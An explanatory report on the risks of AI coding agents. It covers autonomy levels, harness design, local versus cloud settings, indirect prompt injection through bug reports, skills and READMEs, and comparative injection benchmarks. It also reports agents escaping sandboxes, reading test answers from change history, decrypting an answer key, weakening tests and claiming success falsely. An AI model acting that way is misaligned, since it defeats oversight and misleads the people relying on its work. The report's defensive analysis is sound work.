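# Risk profiles of AI coding assistants and how deployment setting changes them

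## What an AI coding assistant does and where it can run

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to help people write software. A large language model is a system trained on text and code that produces new text in reply to a prompt. The first coding assistants only suggested code, but many can now also open and edit files, run commands, install software packages and submit finished changes to a shared project. An assistant that takes actions like these is called a coding agent.

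Most professional programmers now use AI coding assistants. In a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reported in *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells coding agents itself. It reweighted the sample by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products, but people who answer developer surveys may still be keener on new tools than those who don't. Traces in public code also show substantial use, though at a lower rate. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15–19% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showed signs of coding agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found adoption more than twice as high in projects started after late August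 2025 as in an earlier sample, with strong signs that its detection rules missed some use.

### From suggesting code to running it

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these tools. Early aids such as IntelliSense completed a single word or symbol from the file on screen. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions learned from public code. From late 2022, people could ask ChatGPT for code in plain language and copy the result into their projects by hand. Editors such as Cursor let the model read more of the project, so it could propose matching edits in several files at once.

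The next group of tools, including Devin, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code, made changes themselves instead of only proposing them. Some agents now work in the background and open pull requests, which are sets of changes that a project's maintainers can review before merging. At each stage, the assistant gained more access to the development process, and developers checked fewer of its steps.

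### One turn of the agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the actions it requests and enforces the agent's permissions. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, put this as a formula: an agent is a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: the loop itself, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways to add extensions. The smallest harness they studied fits all this into about 100 lines, partly by leaving out coordination altogether. (Researchers also use "harness" for the software that runs an agent through a test, which is a different thing.)

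Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests". The harness adds a good deal to those four words before it calls the model:

- general instructions for the model and a list of the tools it may call;
- a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission;
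- standing guidance from the user or the project;
- the current folder and the type of command shell;
- the developer's request, which comes last.

Much of the agent's standing guidance comes from instruction files, which are project files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of a session. A team might use one to record how to run its tests or which coding style to follow. Some of the agent's tools may come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024. An MCP server can connect the agent to a database, an issue tracker or a chat service. Users can also extend the agent by installing a plugin or skill, which is a package of instructions, code or both.

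The model then returns either a final message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness controls what happens to the request, and most safety controls are applied there. The harness may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action before the agent runs it. Users approve most of these prompts. The harness may also run the command inside a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network that the agent's commands can reach. OpenAI treats these as separate layers in Codex, where the sandbox determines what a command can do and the approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. A sandbox may not cover every tool. In Codex it applies to the built-in command shell, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to supply their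 own safeguards.

Once the command has run, the harness adds its output to the prompt and calls the model again, so each result shapes the next request. For the failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code, and run the tests again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the developer may see only the final message and the changed files.

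The prompt grows with every step, and models can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this may remove detailed instructions from early in a Claude Code conversation. An instruction like "don't touch the payments folder" may no longer be in the prompt two hours after a developer typed it. Anthropic therefore recommends that users put lasting rules in the instruction file.

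### Six levels of autonomy

The amount of human supervision over this loop varies widely. Jha and colleagues sort it into six levels, according to what the agent may do without permission and what a human must approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves | How far a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
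| L1, guided generation | Writes pieces of code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each piece into the project | The copied piece |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of edits | The project, once the person accepts the edits |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests, package installs and external tools | Individual commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, build servers and connected services |
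| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result | Shared infrastructure and live systems |
| L5, self-directed agent | Begins upkeep and improvement work without a request | The rules the agent works under, plus any exceptions to them | Whatever those rules permit |

They say security changes most at L3 and L4. Up to L2 the agent only proposes output, and a bad proposal has no effect until somebody accepts it. At L3 the agent executes actions, so a mistake can do damage during the task, and rejecting the code afterwards may not repair it. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but Anthropic says this does not work for actions that affect databases, deployments or other remote systems.

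At L4 the developer stops approving steps and reviews the outcome, typically a pull request. A flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone has looked for it. A pull request also shows how the code changed but doesn't by itself show which commands the agent ran or what they contacted. Step-by-step supervision gets even harder when one person runs several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found in OpenAI's usage data that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

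The levels describe ways of using an agent, so the same product can appear at several levels. A developer who approves every set of edits uses an agent at L2, and the same agent working unattended in the cloud is at L4. Some setups don't fit the levels well. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, which is the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, a separate model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. The agent runs commands on a laptop, as at L3, but no person approves most of them.

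The last column of the table ties reach to autonomy, but in practice more autonomous agents don't always have greater reach. An unattended agent in a temporary container that holds no passwords may be able to damage very little. A closely supervised agent on a laptop with credentials for a company's live database could do far more harm with a single command that its user approved too quickly. To judge an agent's exposure, meaning what it (or someone steering it) can read, change or contact, one has to know where it runs.

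### Where the model, the commands and the user are

"Local" and "cloud" can refer to where an assistant's model runs, where its commands run, or where the user works. A terminal agent such as Claude Code runs commands on the developer's laptop, while the model usually runs on a provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Command output becomes part of the next prompt, so the text of a file the agent opens generally leaves the laptop too. Some tools let developers avoid this by running the model on the same machine.

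The user's location also doesn't reliably show where an assistant runs. Remote Control, a feature listed in Anthropic's *Glossary*, lets a developer steer a Claude Code session from a phone or browser while the code and commands stay on the developer's own computer. The session looks like a cloud service but has the same exposure as one used directly on that computer. Product names can mislead too. The code editor VS Code has a harness called Local, due for removal by February 2027, but VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* explains that the name does not mean the model runs locally or that the session works offline.

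| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where commands run | Where the user works | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal agent | Provider's servers | Developer's machine | Same machine | Local |
| Terminal agent through Remote Control | Provider's servers | Developer's machine | Phone or browser | Local |
| Agent in a code editor | Provider's servers | Usually the developer's machine | Code editor | Editor |
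| Terminal agent with a downloaded model | Developer's machine | Developer's machine | Same machine | Local |
| Cloud agent | Provider's servers | Remote virtual machine or container | Browser, phone, terminal or editor | Cloud |

In the local setting, a terminal or desktop agent runs its commands on the developer's machine. By default, it has much of the developer's access. Anthropic, for example, tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves, subject to the permissions they set.

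In the editor setting, the developer works with the agent inside a code editor such as VS Code. This mainly changes what the user sees. The commands usually run on the same machine, with access to the same files and credentials. OpenAI therefore groups the Codex editor extension with its terminal tool and relies on the computer's operating system to enforce the sandbox for both. But according to VS Code's *Understand AI agents*, an agent's tools can also run on another computer the editor connects to, or in a development container, which packages a project's tools and dependencies separately from the rest of the machine.

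In the cloud setting, commands run on a remote machine operated by the provider or the developer's employer. Claude Code's web version copies the project into an isolated virtual machine, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in the background and makes its changes on a separate branch of the project. The agent cannot directly reach the developer's personal files, but it can still access the project and use any network access and credentials it has been given. An agent started from an editor also belongs to this setting if it runs in the cloud, because what it can reach depends on where its commands run.

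### Risk and the three sources of harm

Risk here combines the likelihood of a failure with the damage it could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from May 2026, uses the same two components. Anthropic believes that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and receive more access. This is a vendor's assessment of its own products, but the distinction between likelihood and damage doesn't depend on it. Moving an agent from a laptop to a container with no credentials reduces risk by limiting the damage it could do, even though the model remains just as error-prone.

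Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. Misuse can be careless or malicious. A user may ask the agent to skip an annoying check, or tell it to run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. Model misbehaviour occurs when the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own models get out of a sandbox to finish a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. External attackers work through the files, tools and network connections that the agent uses. They may attack the harness with conventional methods, or use prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

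These causes can overlap. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, so the agent received an outside attack as an ordinary request from its user. Jha and colleagues instead use a single "compromised agent" category for both agents that an attacker has manipulated and agents that are merely unreliable. Anthropic's division is more useful for choosing controls, because a filter for hostile text does little to stop a model from deleting the wrong folder unprompted. The value of limiting the agent's environment depends less on the cause. For example, commands running in a sandbox cannot leak a password that never enters it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model's unrequested action or an attacker.

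## Which properties make coding agents riskier than other agents

Coding agents share many hazards with other AI agents. A browser agent, which operates websites by clicking and typing, can follow a hostile instruction hidden in a page. An office agent, which handles email, documents and business software, can send a confidential file to the wrong person. A chat assistant can give dangerous advice, although the user has to act on it. Coding agents are riskier because they usually combine seven risky properties, while other agents have only some of them.

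| Property | What it raises | Chat assistants | Browser agents | Office agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shell for running almost any command | Likelihood and damage | Sometimes, on the provider's servers | Rarely | Increasingly |
| The developer's credentials | Damage | Rarely | The user's logged-in websites | The user's email and business accounts |
| Instructions mixed with untrusted text | Likelihood | In pasted or fetched text | In web pages | In emails and shared documents |
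| Output that runs on other people's systems | Damage | Only if someone copies the code | Rarely | Rarely |
| Long unattended runs | Likelihood and damage | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Supervision that requires reading code | Likelihood | For answers that contain code | Rarely | When the agent writes scripts |
| Software skill that also serves attacks | Likelihood and damage | Same skill, fewer tools | Same skill, fewer tools | Same skill, usually fewer tools |

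The entries describe typical products, and the categories overlap. For example, people already use coding agents to prepare taxes and organise personal notes (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*).

### Information, authority and autonomy

Jha and colleagues, who devised the six autonomy levels, also propose a way to sort such properties. They describe the security of a coding system along three dimensions:

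- **Information** is everything that influences the agent's reasoning, including the developer's prompts, project files, documentation, command output and memory from earlier sessions. Its origin and accuracy affect every later step.
- **Operational authority** is the set of actions the agent has permission to take.
- **Autonomy** is the degree to which the developer leaves decisions to the agent.

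Suppose a coding agent chooses an unsafe login setting because the project's documentation wrongly recommends it. The agent's authority determines whether it can only suggest the setting or also apply it to a live service, and its autonomy determines whether a person sees the change first. Roughly speaking, poor information makes a failure more likely, and broad authority makes it more damaging. Greater autonomy does both, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake and the agent can keep acting on it.

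Jha and colleagues rated the worst outcome of 21 threats at each autonomy level. The possible outcomes, from least to most severe, are a bad suggestion, a flaw in the project's files, harm to a developer's machine or build server, and harm in live systems. Prompt injection can harm the machine or build server at L3, when the agent starts running commands. The worst outcome of insecure code remains a flaw in the project's files until L4, when nobody reviews each change before deployment. At L4, all 21 threats can cause harm in live systems.

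These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on the literature, of how bad each threat could get, not how often it occurs. Each level combines authority and autonomy, so the ratings can't separate the two.

### A shell, credentials and code that runs elsewhere

Most agents act through predefined tools. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a simple banking agent that can read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer money. Each tool can contain its own checks, such as one that blocks prohibited transactions. A coding agent has a shell, the text interface through which people run programs, and it writes new scripts as it works, so it can do almost anything its user could do by typing a command. The designer can't list all those actions beforehand or build a check into each one.

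The missing checks make mistakes more likely to take effect and increase the damage they can do. Ivanov and colleagues gave a coding agent a shell and database credentials, then asked it to run business processes at a fictional company. In one task, the agent had to buy only from American vendors. It wrote a script that guessed each vendor's nationality from the company name, although the database contained a country field. A purpose-built purchasing tool could have checked each vendor's country.

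Some personal agents can run shell commands too. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. These agents can also read email, manage calendars and install new skills for themselves. Within about six months of its release in November 2025, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Pirch and colleagues believe these agents have the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface of any publicly available agents. They excluded coding agents because they consider them more tightly controlled, which fits a hosted coding service better than a terminal agent running with its user's full permissions.

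How much damage an agent can do through a shell depends heavily on the credentials it can reach. A developer's machine may hold keys to source code, cloud services and company databases. *SkillGate* (2026) notes that any outside text that steers the agent inherits the developer's privileges. *SkillShield* (2026) lists deleted files and installed backdoors among the possible results of a successful attack. OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a compromised agent could do as much damage as a compromised developer workstation.

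A hijacked coding agent is an example of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Browser and office agents have the same weakness, and for an individual, a hijacked bank session could be worse than a hijacked code project. But a developer's credentials often give access to systems that many other people depend on.

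A coding agent's work can also cause harm after the agent has stopped. OWASP warns that agents edit build scripts and deployment settings as well as application code, and that other systems run these files automatically, often with elevated privileges. An office agent's report may mislead its readers, but it doesn't normally run on their computers. A flaw in a widely used software package can reach everyone who installs it, perhaps weeks after the agent wrote it. A sandbox around the agent doesn't protect those people, because the code runs outside it.

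### Text that may or may not be an instruction

Every agent built on a language model has trouble separating instructions from data. The harness combines the user's request, retrieved files and tool output into one prompt, and nothing in that prompt enforces a boundary between them. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four OpenClaw-style agents they tested. Browser agents have the same problem with web pages, as do office agents with emails.

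Software projects make it harder to distinguish instructions an agent should follow from those it shouldn't, because much of their text is meant to give instructions. A project's introductory file may list installation commands, and an instruction file describes how the agent should work. A filter that blocked every command found in documentation would also block ordinary work. Jha and colleagues therefore call the distinction inherently ambiguous in software repositories.

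Outsiders can often write some of the text that a coding agent reads. In a public project, a stranger may be able to open a bug report or comment on a proposed change. OWASP also lists error messages and the release notes of other packages as places where hostile instructions can appear. Each of these makes an agent more likely to read something harmful while doing a routine task.

Makers of coding agents have mostly responded to hostile text by restricting the agents' actions instead of filtering the text, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). This makes sense when a filter can't reliably distinguish an attack from an installation guide. The restrictions limit the damage, but the agent can still read hostile text and be misled by it.

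### Long runs and work that is hard to check

The chance of a failure grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose each step independently had a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A ten-step task would then cause harm about 1% of the time, and a 300-step task about 26% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since an early mistake can cause later ones and an agent may also notice and correct an error. When a person reviews the work only at the end, the agent has more time to build on a mistake.

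A sequence of actions may also be harmful even though no single step looks wrong. Jha and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent has permission to read a private file and to publish a change, and the harm comes from doing one after the other. Other agents share this risk. OpenClaw-style agents can start tasks on a schedule, and many office processes involve long chains of actions.

Checking a coding agent's work takes specialist knowledge. Most people can judge whether a browser agent should press a button marked "Pay now", but far fewer can judge whether a shell command should run. Even an expert needs time to review changes across dozens of files. Jha and colleagues warn that fluent explanations and tidy code can lead developers to examine an agent's work less carefully than a colleague's.

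The agent's own account is a poor substitute for that review. In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the requirements. They attribute this to uneven feedback, because faulty code produced error messages but the business software rarely flagged a bad purchase or a broken company policy. This suggests that a coding agent may be less reliable in office work, where it gets fewer signals that it has made a mistake.

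### Software skill that also serves attacks

A model that can find and repair bugs can also help someone exploit them. Chat assistants and browser agents may have this skill too, because it comes from the underlying model. A coding agent also has an environment where it can write programs, run them and learn from the results. *Breaking the Code* (2025) found that the same models complied with harmful requests more often inside a coding agent than when researchers queried them directly.

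A coding agent can also use this skill to get around its own restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's change history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. An agent without a shell would have had far fewer ways to do either.

Capability falls outside Jha and colleagues' three dimensions. Two agents could have the same information, authority and autonomy and still differ greatly in the harm they could do. Anthropic counts capability towards potential damage, and in April 2026 it considered that damage too great to ship its Claude Mythos Preview model. It expected to release similarly capable models more broadly as defenders secured critical systems.

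### Studies that compare types of agent

Few studies have put different types of agent through comparable tests. Three from 2026 compare how often prompt injection succeeds, and their results conflict.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attempts succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents, 3.13% against agents operating a graphical screen, and 4.82% against agents with predefined tools for areas such as shopping and finance. The lower rate for coding agents may partly reflect where participants chose to spend their effort. The researchers also suggest that their coding scenarios, which they drew from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training.

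Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more vulnerable to attack in a coding harness than in a browser. Together, the two models resisted all 140 attacks in multi-step browser tasks. In the coding harness, the most effective attack method succeeded every time against Claude and 79% of the time against GPT-5.4. The average success rate across the methods tested was 33% against Claude and 67% against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that safety training has concentrated on browsers.

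That conclusion may be right, but the browser attacks came through web pages, while the coding attacks came through skill files, which an agent loads as guidance. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, across their tests, attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 22.2% for attacks through content in the agent's surroundings, such as emails. The delivery method, rather than coding itself, could therefore explain some of Saban's gap.

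Chen and colleagues also offer the broadest comparison. They tested eight combinations of harness and model in 14 simulated areas of work. The table gives four of the eight, with the share of third-party attacks that succeeded:

| Harness and model | Coding | Office workflow | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% | 35.8% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 63.1% | 24.8% |
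| OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 26.1% | 27.6% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 7.9% | 42.4% | 17.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often in coding than in browser tasks for five of the eight combinations, and more often in coding than in office workflows for six. Small differences mean little, because the attackers' goals differed between areas and the team had selected attacks that worked on another agent. But the last row shows that changing the model can reverse the order.

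These studies don't establish that coding agents are generally easier to hijack than other agents, and they don't compare how much damage a successful attack does in each type. The case for treating coding agents as riskier therefore depends mainly on what they can access, which is an argument from their design more than a measured result.

### Three Anthropic products with different boundaries

Anthropic weighed these properties for several of its products. The chat service claude.ai can run code on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code works on a developer's machine, and Claude Cowork does general office tasks on a user's desktop.

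| Product | Typical user | Main boundary | What the agent could damage | What the user must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | General public | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of that container | Nothing about the commands |
| Claude Code | Developers | Permission prompts and a sandbox on the user's machine | The local project folder | Whether a shell command is safe |
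| Claude Cowork | Office workers | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | Which folders to share |

The damage column follows Anthropic's own assessment and applies only if the sandbox boundary holds. The agent can reach further through connected services or a command that the user allows outside the sandbox.

Code run in claude.ai can't access the user's own files, and its workspace lasts only for the session. This keeps the possible damage small but also limits what Claude can do. Anthropic's main security task was to protect its own servers and keep customers separate, as hosting companies have long had to do.

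Claude Code would be much less useful under those limits, because developers want it to work with their files, shell and network. Anthropic judged that developers could assess the risks, since they understand shell commands and already install software from untrusted sources. The first version could read files freely but had to ask permission before writing, running shell commands or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. It reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

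Anthropic didn't expect office workers using Cowork to judge shell commands, so it put the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The agent can access only selected folders, and passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that can let a command run without restrictions, but Cowork's original design had no component that could do this. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine because a startup failure made the whole product unusable, though commands still run inside it.

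Cowork therefore got a stronger boundary than Claude Code, even though its users aren't writing software. Anthropic based the choice on both what the agent could do and how well users could supervise it. Its account explains these decisions but doesn't compare incident rates, so readers can't tell from it which product is safest in practice.

The stronger boundary also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, and it left a gap in Cowork's network filter, which allowed all traffic to Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file could therefore make Cowork send the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own access token.

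### Reasons coding agents may be easier to secure

Software developers already use version control to recover from their own mistakes. It records changes to a project, so they can also restore earlier code after an agent makes a bad edit. An office agent can't undo a sent email as easily. Version control removes much of the risk of giving an agent a shell inside the project, provided the developer saved a good version first. It can't undo a password leak, restore a deleted database, or recall code that other people have already installed.

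Tests and review can catch faulty code before it reaches users. They also give coding agents clearer feedback than most office tasks do. But OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete tests or weaken what they check to get a passing result. Reviewers who focus on the requested change may also miss edits to unrelated files. Neither tests nor review can stop a harmful command that the agent has already run.

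Technical skill helps developers supervise coding agents, as Anthropic assumed when it designed Claude Code. But it doesn't prevent fatigue, and not every user has it. Jha and colleagues note that people with little or no programming experience now build and publish whole applications through conversation. These users have an agent that can write and run code, but they lack the knowledge to check that code.

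Isolation tools are the strongest reason for optimism. Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes existed long before coding agents, and attackers have tested them for years. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of the weaknesses they found in personal agents. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the standard isolation tools worked while the network filter it built itself failed.

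Coding is also easier to isolate than much browser or office work. An agent can edit and test a copy of a project without touching the original, but it can't book a flight or answer an email without acting on a live account. Working on an isolated copy can limit the damage an agent does through shell access, over a long run, or by following a hostile instruction. Isolation helps less with credentials, because an agent with a valid key to a remote service can misuse that service even from inside a sandbox that works properly.

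## Attacks through the text, tools and plugins a coding agent uses

An attacker can misuse a coding agent's access without breaking into the developer's computer. Writing text that the agent reads, or publishing a plugin that the developer installs, may be enough.

### How text becomes an action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported in a public project. Besides a description of the bug, the report contains an instruction for any AI agent that reads it. The instruction can then take effect in four steps:

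1. The agent fetches the report, and the harness adds its full text to the prompt.
2. The model treats the stranger's instruction as part of its task.
3. The model returns a tool call that would carry out the instruction.
4. The harness checks the call against its permission settings and, if they allow it, runs the call with the developer's access.

When a hostile tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the final call looks like any other request from the model. Anthropic warns that the log then shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results as they arrive, although this slows the agent down.

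Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent retrieves. In a direct injection, the text arrives as the user's own message, for example when an employee pastes in a prompt from a phishing email. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and reports indirect attacks through instruction files, code comments, bug reports, pull requests, package descriptions, web pages and the descriptions of an agent's tools.

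Even a trustworthy tool can fetch malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a malicious README, a project's introductory file, into the prompt. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because every agent that opens the file receives the same text.

### Injection, poisoned context and malicious code

Attackers can also harm a project without instructing the model, either by giving it false information or by supplying a program that does the damage itself.

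| Attack | What the attacker supplies | How the harm happens | Must the model be fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction in text the agent reads | The model follows the instruction | Yes |
| Context poisoning | False or misleading information | The model pursues the user's real goal on a bad basis | Yes |
| Malicious plugin code | A program | The program runs on the user's machine | No |

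The faulty documentation in the previous section, which led an agent to choose an unsafe login setting, is an example of poisoned context. A filter that looks for hostile instructions can miss such a page, because the page may not contain any.

Some of the agent's context also carries over from one session to the next. Anthropic lists product memory, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker's text gets into any of these, the harness loads it again each time the agent starts, perhaps weeks after the agent read the original web page or bug report. Maloyan and Namiot also describe attacks that spread by themselves, in which one agent writes the hostile text into a pull request that another agent later reads.

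A single plugin can carry all three attacks, because it may contain instructions, reference material and code. Companies can already read the code, verify its signature and pin the version they install. Anthropic points out that these measures address the risk of running bad code but not the risk that the plugin's text, or the data it fetches, will mislead the model.

### Why filters struggle with documentation

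Project documentation contains many legitimate commands, so a filter can't block them all. An instruction to run a setup script before the tests is part of an attack only if the script is malicious. To judge the instruction, a filter would need information about what the script does, who wrote it and whether the developer's task requires it.

Attackers can also reword or encode their instructions. Maloyan and Namiot argue that filters based on known patterns will always lag behind, because no finite set of patterns can cover every way to phrase an instruction.

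The effect of an action often depends on facts that aren't in the text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that uploading code can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. The classifier that checks Claude Code's proposed actions therefore looks up whether the destination is public or private. This way, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether a sentence in a README is hostile, but the approach only helps with actions whose danger the classifier can recognise.

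### One attempt and a hundred

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public contest described earlier, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt to earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%, according to Anthropic.

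Repetition alone could produce a gap of this size. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The measured figure is lower partly because attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one attack in a given situation will often resist similar ones, but it may fail repeatedly in another situation.

The same pattern is clearer in an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. In some scenarios, evidently, nothing the attackers tried worked.

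The relevant figure depends on the attacker. The chance of success is closer to the single-attempt rate for someone who plants one hostile comment and waits for one agent to read it, and closer to the higher rate for someone who can place text in many projects or test the attack on their own copy of the product.

### Fixed attacks and tailored attacks

Gray Swan has since built a new benchmark from attacks submitted to its public contests. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported in August 2026 that the new benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the top score on it. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, uses a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models.

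The same card reports a harder test, limited to coding. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran the attacker unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Probes are detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions.

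| Model, with extended reasoning | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Tailored coding attacks, no probes | Tailored coding attacks, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |

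The fixed attacks cover coding, other tools and control of a graphical screen. In coding, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but the tailored attacker succeeded against the same model at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. The first figure alone would give a developer a very misleading idea of how the model copes with a determined attacker.

Tailoring the attacks also changes the ranking of models. Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks, but the tailored ones succeeded more than three times as often against it as against Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than both on the tailored attacks, which succeeded 0.3% of the time and broke 7 scenarios.

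Anthropic calls the tailored test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which the agent will read their text, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, which is a fair reason not to read 9.26% as a real-world rate. The fixed benchmark can also mislead, because models can improve on known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns against relying on such tests.

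The fixed results are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its cybersecurity and biology classifiers switched on, and these sometimes pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, so its coding result partly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior. Second, the attack set changes between versions. TechFeed reported that Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% on a version with 28 scenarios and 4.8% on the enlarged version, although the new classifier rule may account for some of the difference.

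Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. It left out older Claude models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks made for a particular model tend to work better on it. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

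### Claude Code and Codex in the same test

Developers use a model inside a product with its own safeguards, so a test of the whole product is more useful to them. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which compared the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July 2026. The company ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

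| Model | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with an automated reviewer | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, with an automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 42 successes in 720 attempts with auto-review and 137 with full access, so auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that worked with full access. The Claude models themselves resisted almost all of these particular attacks, even without permission checks, so this test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

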